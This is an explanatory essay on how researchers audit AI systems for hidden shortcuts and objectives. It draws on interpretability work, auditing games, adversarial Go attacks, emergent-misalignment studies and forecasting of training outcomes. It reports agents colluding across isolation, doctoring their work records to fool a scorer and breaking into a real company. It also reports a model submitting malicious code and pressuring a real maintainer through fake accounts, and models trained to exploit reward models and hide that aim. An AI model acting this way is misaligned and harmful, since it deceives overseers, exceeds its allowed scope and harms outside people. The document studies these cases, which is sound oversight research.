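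Another problem with using language models as predictors is that they can score well without seeing any explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models explanations of small classifiers, such as one that reads a biography and names the person's occupation. The language models then predicted the classifiers' labels for new texts, half of which the classifiers had got wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, language models given only the task and the label names scored above 70%, so they must have shared some of the classifiers' mistakes.

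Explanations made little difference to most of these predictions, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. One method linked the label "dentist" to dentistry and teeth, while another gave a list about professors and scholarship as evidence against the label. Predictors averaged 71.2% with either method. Poché and colleagues think the predictors mostly solved the task themselves without using the explanations, though they haven't proved it. Explanations helped more when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

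Testers can try to prevent this by replacing the labels with names like "Class 0". But when they did, the best-scoring explanation revealed only which label "Class 0" stood for, and nothing about how the classifier worked. An explanation's score can therefore be too low if people bypass it, or too high if it leaks the labels.

### What readers can learn from written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the model uses this text to produce its answer, the text could be a better guide than an explanation written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues found that chains of thought also helped their predictors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to reflect the real process when a model needs it to solve the problem.

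A model's written reasoning can still leave out what drove its answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it only four times. A shortcut could rely on list position in this way, and someone reading the model's reasoning would not have learned that position mattered. A model's explanation of how it did a sum can likewise differ from how it computed the answer.

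*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that the usual tests of whether explanations are faithful don't suit language models. The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, and asking for an explanation can change how well the model answers. A single comparison of two outputs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of the prompt 30 times, which gives stronger evidence.

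Readers might also misunderstand reasoning that does contain the real causes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people with degrees on reasoning that two models had written for school maths problems. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences was a cause of the later one.

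In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The later sentence gave the length of each sprint. Of the four options, the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model wrote about what to find first instead of giving the length. Another option restated the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious choice. But without that restatement, the model could still read the length in the problem itself.

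Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than with Qwen-3's (21%), which suggests that some models' reasoning is easier to follow.

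These results are less damaging than they look, because the test measured which sentence changed the next thing the model wrote, and this need not affect the final answer. Someone who picked the sentence with the 60 metres may still have understood how the problem gets solved. Removing one sentence is also a crude intervention, since *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often restate the missing idea later.

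It is more informative to let the model continue from a given point many times and see where it ends up. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this approach to measure how much a sentence changes the distribution of final answers. Du and colleagues use a similar measure:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

A model checked its work twice while solving a geometry problem. The first check, of whether it had set up the problem wrongly, didn't change the chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second check, of one point's coordinates, found a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, so the importance of that step was 0.42.

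Du and colleagues tested whether language models, rather than people, could pick out such steps by reading. Only about 2% of steps made a substantial difference. Noise in the measurements limited the score a judge could achieve, and the best judge without special training reached about a ninth of that maximum. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of it when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. Part of their success with wrong answers may be due to a shortcut, because the step that states a wrong answer is often the decisive one, and a judge can do fairly well by always choosing it.

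An overseer can still use written reasoning to find a shortcut if the text mentions it. If Ines's system wrote "red tape, so fragile", she could test whether the tape affected its answer. But if it wrote only about the shape of the box, she couldn't conclude that the tape made no difference.

### Showing people a model's internal activity

Explanations can be based on a model's internal activity rather than its own words. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) gave people a chart based on this activity. They asked 80 Americans to write a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour, for a companion that would give emotional support. Before chatting with it, participants predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy.

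For each trait, the researchers first had the model respond under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. The difference between the average internal activity in the two cases gave them a direction, b. They then scored a participant's prompt by how far the activity it produced, a, pointed in that direction:

score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The researchers adjusted the scores to make traits comparable and found that participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. People overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be. Still, people who predicted more empathy tended to have chatbots that scored higher on empathy (a correlation of 0.68), so they weren't guessing at random.

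However, the scores measure the model's activity after it reads the prompt, not how it behaved in conversation. They are also less reliable for some traits. When the researchers checked them against prompts written to show a trait at five strengths, the strength accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the best trait but only 34% for hallucination. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the same scale may have exaggerated the errors. The study is therefore only suggestive about how well people predict a chatbot's behaviour.

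About half of the participants saw a chart of the scores before they chatted. They rated it as very helpful (5.98 out of 7), and afterwards trusted their chatbot somewhat more than the others did (5.60 versus 5.13). This effect is uncertain, because trust didn't change significantly more in one group than in the other during the study. The chart made no significant difference to how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour, how often they revised their prompts, or what their chatbots were like. The researchers didn't test whether people's predictions became more accurate.

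Karvonen and colleagues did test accuracy, using language models as predictors. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, with the help of three tools that describe the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, and the same was true when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But one tool writes free-form descriptions, and these included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A readout from Ines's system could likewise list both "red tape" and "fragile" without showing whether the first had led to the second. She could find out by changing the tape on one parcel.

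## What investigators find by experiments and by looking inside

Researchers with full access to an AI system can change its inputs, search the examples it learned from, and alter its internal activity while it works. If skilled people still struggle to identify the system's shortcuts with this access, poor access can't be the only reason that overseers find it hard.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

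*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers worked with a replacement model. It imitates parts of the original using 30 million "features" that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, graphs how these features influence each other as the model produces an answer.

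For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run side by side:

1. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. This path estimates the size of the answer.
2. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to an entry in a memorised table, which gives a last digit of 5.
3. The two results combine to give 95. Among the numbers ending in 5, 95 is only 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away.

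When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the one and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process.

An overseer who believed the explanation would expect the wrong mistakes. The model's method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, so it is a shortcut only when the estimate is further off. If the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A pupil who forgot to carry the one would also write 85, so this mistake wouldn't show which method produced it. A sum with nothing to carry, such as 31 + 42, might. The forgetful pupil would still get 73, but a system with a poor estimate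 could answer 63 or 83.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by altering the original model. In one test, the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the table entry for 6 + 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 = 18 does.

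The researchers also asked whether the model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, or has simply memorised the answer. They found signs of both. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when they swapped the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside it. An overseer who asks whether a system reasons or takes a shortcut may therefore find that it does both at once.

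These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Each graph also explains only one answer to one prompt, so researchers have to test whether the model uses the same method elsewhere.

### Changing one thing at a time

Swapping 6 + 9 for 9 + 9 follows the same logic as a counterfactual test, in which someone changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The tester needs to state the prediction beforehand and, if the system's outputs vary, run each version many times. The result is a difference between two probabilities:

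effect of the feature = P(output | original feature) − P(output | changed feature)

Suppose Ines suspects that the system relies on red tape to identify fragile boxes. She takes 50 boxes of glassware with red tape, all of which the system marks as fragile, and replaces the red tape with brown. The system now marks only three of them as fragile, so the effect is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. To check that the tape's colour caused the change, rather than the handling, she also replaces the tape on another 50 boxes with fresh red tape. If those labels stay the same, she has good evidence for her hypothesis.

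A test is harder to interpret when the system's answer doesn't change. Suppose the system marks a parcel as fragile if it has red tape or a wine-glass sticker, and every parcel in the test has both. Removing only the tape or only the sticker makes no difference, because the other cue is still there. An investigator who ran both tests carefully could conclude that the system uses neither cue, when it uses both. She would have to remove both at once to find out.

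A counterfactual test also can't supply its own hypothesis, so somebody has to suspect the tape first.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied how investigators find the right hypothesis. One group of researchers trained a model to have a flaw, and four teams who knew nothing about the flaw tried to find it.

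The flaw involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The trainers first used invented documents to teach the model about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these mistakes. The model went on to exploit the other five as well, and sometimes new ones it read about in a prompt. It behaved as if its aim were to do whatever a reward model would score highly. This is a shortcut because a high score usually accompanies a good answer but doesn't make it good. The trainers also taught the model to hide this aim when questioned.

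The teams had about three days to explain one odd habit and list other behaviours with the same cause. The model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, although it had never practised this in training. A team succeeded if it identified the cause and more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total hours of work by all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internals and its training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
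| 2 | The model's internals and its training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and, in practice, only prompts to the model | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Only prompts to the model | No discovery in more than 14 | More than 70 |

A single researcher made Team 1's discovery, using features similar to those in the addition study. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them responded to text about the biases of reward models, which led the researcher to the invented documents in the training data.

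Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its oddities, such as recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer. They examined the features that were active when the model changed the subject like this, then similar features. Eventually they gave the model a list of all the strange behaviours they had found. The eighth most active feature as the model processed the list was about reward models' biases.

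Team 3 had agreed not to use features of this kind. They wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, as though the model were privately planning what not to mention, and had the model continue from there hundreds of times. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford. The team were about to search the training data for these terms when they found one of the invented documents through a luckier search. They had noticed an invented person's name in a training example and looked for it elsewhere, and the document contained the same name.

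Team 4, from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the behaviours. They noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy on average, but they couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd behaviour into it directly. The model could list all 52 mistakes when asked about the "Oxford study on reward model biases", but team 4 had no reason to ask about that study.

The comparison between teams 3 and 4 is the most informative, because both relied on prompts and only team 3 could search the training data, but the teams also differed in size and background. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the features in team 1's solution, although investigators would generally need to know roughly what to search for.

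The game was also unusually easy because the training data described the flaw explicitly. Only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts mentioned it, but anyone who read one of them would understand it. The training data of Ines's system would include no document explaining that the system relies on the tape. It would contain many boxes of glassware with red tape, and somebody would have to notice that the tape was what they had in common.

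### Evidence that doesn't become a hypothesis

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created many more cases to investigate. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

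The investigator in this study is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, usually with one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the investigation as a success if any of the ten is right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

Using conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write many different openings for a text and shows the agent how the model under investigation continues them. Tools that read or alter internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, though some helped with the easier models. One meant to make a model more honest lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

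Some tools produced good evidence about a hidden behaviour when the researchers tested them separately, but did little to help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues give three main reasons. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, sometimes couldn't distinguish useful results from noise, and sometimes had the evidence but didn't turn it into the right hypothesis, which better tools alone would not solve.

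The agent runs on a small model, so its results are a poor guide to what skilled people could do with the same tools. The success rates also overstate what an overseer would learn, since someone with ten theories about a system still has to work out which is right. On the other hand, the researchers had trained these models to conceal their behaviour, so ordinary shortcuts, which involve no concealment, may be easier to find.

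Success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. When they had learned from documents describing it, investigations with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less when the models had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all if they had also had the stronger training against admitting it. The results for examples are more relevant here, because AI systems usually pick up shortcuts from examples.

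### A flaw in Go programs that experts had missed

A computer can sometimes search for an AI system's failures without a hypothesis about what causes them. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, by rewarding it for winning against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to win more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, although it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

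In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of its own. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere as if the ring were safe, and reacts too late to save it.

Once people had seen these games, they could understand the flaw and use it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer. The technique also worked against other leading programs.

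Professional players had studied with superhuman programs for years without finding this weakness, perhaps partly because they projected their own abilities onto the programs. Counting the empty points around a group is one of the first things a beginner learns, so a player would have little reason to wonder whether a program that beats world champions can do it. People also find a ring no harder to assess than many other shapes.

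People can now predict when KataGo is likely to make this mistake, but that doesn't explain why it does. One possible cause was the type of network that most Go programs use, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. To test this, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the program had the same weakness.

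Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences. One trained KataGo on positions containing such rings, as its developers had already begun to do. The other alternated between training new adversaries and training the program to resist them. These defences helped against attacks the program had already met, but newly trained adversaries beat all three defended programs in most games. As of that study, researchers had not been able to remove the flaw, even with an exact description of it and unlimited examples.

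Automated search suits Go because every game has a clear winner and a computer can play millions of them. It is harder to use when recognising a failure requires judgement. For example, a search for parcels that Ines's system gets wrong would need someone or something to judge which parcels are really fragile.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked another company

In the experiments so far, somebody had planted the flaw or could tell at once when the system failed. Investigators of real incidents have to work out afterwards why a system acted as it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an early report by The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation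 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August.

Each task required an agent to obtain a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They would have had no reason to go on after that if they had wanted only the answers.

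The agents' messages and written reasoning explain their behavior. They had concluded from the paper describing the test that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They called agents that had already seen their flag "poisoned" and sometimes warned new arrivals not to look. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which METR concludes was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about.

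This is inverse planning applied to agents with a false belief, as with Janet and the notches. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the scorer worked would have to attribute the attack to some other goal, such as stealing answers or doing damage. Unlike Janet, whose thoughts nobody could read, the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files.

The size of this record was also a problem. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst described an agent's action without making clear that the action was deceptive.

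The agents had also been looking for ways to alter their own records to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it did. This probably doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because all the examples METR saw were small and the agents' reasoning was consistent across many transcripts. Such disguises would matter much more if the agents were trying to mislead the investigators.

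Investigators could have gotten stronger evidence from a counterfactual test in which they told agents in the same position that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right about the motive, most of these agents should submit the flag and stop. But METR couldn't run the internal model most involved in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

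The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was able to run tests of this kind on another incident from the same month. It had been testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on hacking tasks in a simulated network, and the model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

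During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". The obvious explanation is that it mistook them for characters in the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing what the model knew.

In a task this long, the model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would be harmful and outside the scope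 of its task.

If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Evidence about who would be harmed changed the model's answers, but not what it did. After about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

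All but one of the six other models, Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the investigators simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three of the seven models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favours conclusions that would allow it to finish its task. They base this partly on the reasons it gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the inference:

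P(AI | file) / P(person | file) = [P(file | AI) / P(file | person)] × [P(AI) / P(person)]

A person who uses AI coding assistants would have such a file too. If the file is equally likely in both cases, the first fraction on the right is 1, and finding it should not change the odds.

The investigators listed 15 types of reasoning they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite one. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either.

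Some of the runs may have another explanation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model may leave out whether the target is real when it decides what to do, even though it can answer a question about it. This would be a simplification similar to that of the orbit network, which may have encoded the force without using it on new tasks.

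The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the model doesn't consider possible victims, making it do so before each action should reduce the attacks. If its reasoning is motivated, this step may just lead it to produce more excuses. Both explanations could be true, and the replays don't measure how much each contributes.

The replays were also entirely simulated, unlike the original incident, which involved a real maintainer. A model could therefore be right to suspect a simulation, a weakness that is hard to avoid. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. They judge that their main findings about Mythos 5 still hold.

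### The same restraint for different reasons

To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges, again in simulation. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model did not try, they checked its written reasoning for the cause.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
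|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but an overseer should expect them to behave differently. If GPT-5.5 held back because the attack looked too difficult, it might attack when doing so is easier or when it has better tools. An overseer who counted only the attacks would have no reason to expect this. But the evidence comes from the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect the real cause of their behavior, and the investigators had trouble classifying some of it.

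The newer Claude models may have scored low because they have become safer, or because they have become better at recognising a test. They suspected that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to either explanation. To separate the two, they would need a test that the models can't recognise, which becomes harder to build as the models improve.

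### What more access would settle

Being able to rerun a system made the largest difference in the real investigations. AISI could show that the obvious explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour was at best incomplete, while METR had a plausible explanation that it couldn't test on the model most involved. Reruns are less useful when people don't know what to vary, as team 4 found. Training data helped the other teams with that problem, but it contained the answer explicitly. Examining internal activity can reveal things that neither a system's behaviour nor its own explanations would suggest, such as the two paths in the addition example, but so far this works reliably only for some prompts.

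Investigators are still largely guessing about where a behaviour came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured completing tasks over respecting their limits, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training. Knowing the origin would affect what an overseer should expect next. A habit learned from hacking exercises might stay confined to them, while one learned from rewards for finishing any kind of work could appear almost anywhere. METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, The Decoder reports.

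## Whether researchers can forecast what training will produce

If researchers understood how training produces a behaviour, they could predict what a model will do before anybody trains it. Prediction is a stricter test of that understanding than explaining a system they can already watch. Training data usually fit many rules, and a forecaster has to guess which one the model will adopt. For example, the parcels at Ines's depot fit both "glassware is fragile" and "red tape means fragile". To forecast from the records alone that the system would learn the second rule, somebody would have to know which features it picks up.

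Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" both fit that training. The researcher who writes as TurnTrout reports that the network reached the cheese almost every time in training, but in other mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A forecaster who had chosen either rule would have been partly wrong. When TurnTrout's team studied this network, each member wrote down predictions along the way so that they wouldn't later believe they had known the results all along.

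### Insecure code and broad malice

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the best-known surprise of this kind in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code. The researchers classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. These included claims that AIs should enslave humans, dangerous advice and admiration for Nazis. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

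In a talk that April, Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, described several variations on the training data.

| What the researchers trained the model on | Broadly misaligned answers? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw unmentioned | Yes |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a legitimate purpose | Almost none |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Almost none |
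| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Only with the trigger |
| Number sequences that include numbers such as 666 and 911 | Yes, if the questions are laid out like the training data |

The third row is the most informative. The assistant still writes insecure code, but the user has asked for it, for example to use in a computer security class. A forecaster who looked only at the code would have expected the same result as in the first row.

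Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference. Compare a broad rule, "be malicious", with a narrow one, "be malicious when writing code and helpful otherwise":

P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = [P(data | broad) / P(data | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

Both rules predict the insecure code equally well, so the first fraction on the right is about 1, and the outcome depends on which rule was more probable before the fine-tuning. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that a generally bad character is more probable, because the text that models first learn from contains few characters who are malicious about code but ethical about everything else. If the user in the training data asks for the flaws, an ordinary helpful assistant would write them too, so the data don't favour a malicious character. Evans doesn't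 consider this a full explanation, since networks can also learn very narrow behaviours.

Nobody on the team had forecast the effect. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that collects reactions to the result, Betley explains that the team had trained these models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. The models' outputs described them as poorly aligned with human values, and the team decided to check.

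### What other researchers expected

Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to read a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and judge how surprising each would be. According to Evans's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans calls this "a little survey" and doesn't give the number of respondents or their ratings.

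Mixing real findings with invented ones was a good method because it kept hindsight from influencing the answers. It also made the task easier than real forecasting, since respondents only had to recognise the result as likely, not think of it themselves. But without the numbers, nobody can tell whether a few respondents expected the result, or how much more surprising they found it than the invented ones.

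The survey is still better evidence than what people said afterwards. Many commenters called the result obvious, as people tend to do once they know the answer (the curse of knowledge). Another commenter, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but still admitted to being surprised. Mowshowitz gives this prediction only modest credit because Fraser didn't say what the disturbance would be.

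Experts also struggle to forecast more ordinary experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers in language technology which of two methods would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on past results and given a literature search tool was right on 64.4%. The difference was only seven pairs, but the system also reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. The questions were about which method works better rather than which rule a model will learn, so the results are indirect evidence about forecasting shortcuts.

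### Forecasting from the untrained model

A model's internal activity before fine-tuning contains some information about what fine-tuning will do to it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded this activity for the requests in a harmful training set and for 822 test prompts from real chatbot conversations. They then measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training request:

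distance = 1 − cosine similarity (activity for the test prompt, average activity for the training requests)

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, after fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

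The figure of −0.73 overstates how well anyone could forecast a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. In three of their four datasets, all except insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character. When they rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions, although the content was the same. A model that had become malicious shouldn't be so sensitive to format. But Evans had found more misalignment when questions looked like the training data, so the model may become more malicious in general and show it most in familiar settings.

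Distance also can't predict whether training will cause misbehaviour at all, which is what surprised people. It depends only on the requests, so a dataset that answered the same requests with secure code would be exactly as close to every test prompt. Once somebody knows that the training will cause misbehaviour, distance can help predict where it will spread.

### Forecasting from the training data

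In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether training will cause misbehaviour at all. A typical question is whether fine-tuning a certain model on sycophantic business advice will make it more deceptive. They fine-tuned 17 models on various selections from 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and power-seeking, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the bad answer significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless training would cause.

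Their forecaster first has a language model inspect the dataset and report any worrying patterns. A second model then scores how coherently the data push towards each failure. A simple formula combines four signals into a probability, p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Here α is how often this failure emerged in other training runs, γ is how coherently the data push towards it, B is the highest such score for any of the 16 failures, and b is how often the model already chose the bad answer. All four are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are each one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%. If only b is one standard deviation higher, the forecast falls slightly, to 10%.

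For the test, Chen and colleagues held out the five strongest models and nine datasets, which gave 426 new questions. They measured performance partly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, asked about its own future behaviour | 0.448 |
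| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| How often each failure emerged in other runs (α alone) | 0.713 |
| Leading models shown how weaker models turned out on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues' forecaster | 0.801 |

The most natural baseline is a majority vote, which predicts that the new model will develop the failure if most of the 12 weaker models did after training on the same data. Chen and colleagues report that their forecaster beats this vote on all three of their measures, although they show the margin only in a chart. The vote had the advantage of using results from other models trained on the data. But a yes-or-no vote can't express doubt, which counts against it on two of the measures, so the share of weaker models that failed might have been a stronger baseline.

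The forecaster's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the failure emerged and cases where it didn't, was 69.7%. Failures emerged in about 22 of every 100 test cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it would catch about 15 of those 22 and raise 24 false alarms. About seven of the 61 cases it predicted were safe would still fail, so the risk of failure in those cases would be about 11%, roughly half the original 22%. That is useful for deciding what to inspect first but too weak for approving a dataset without testing the trained model.

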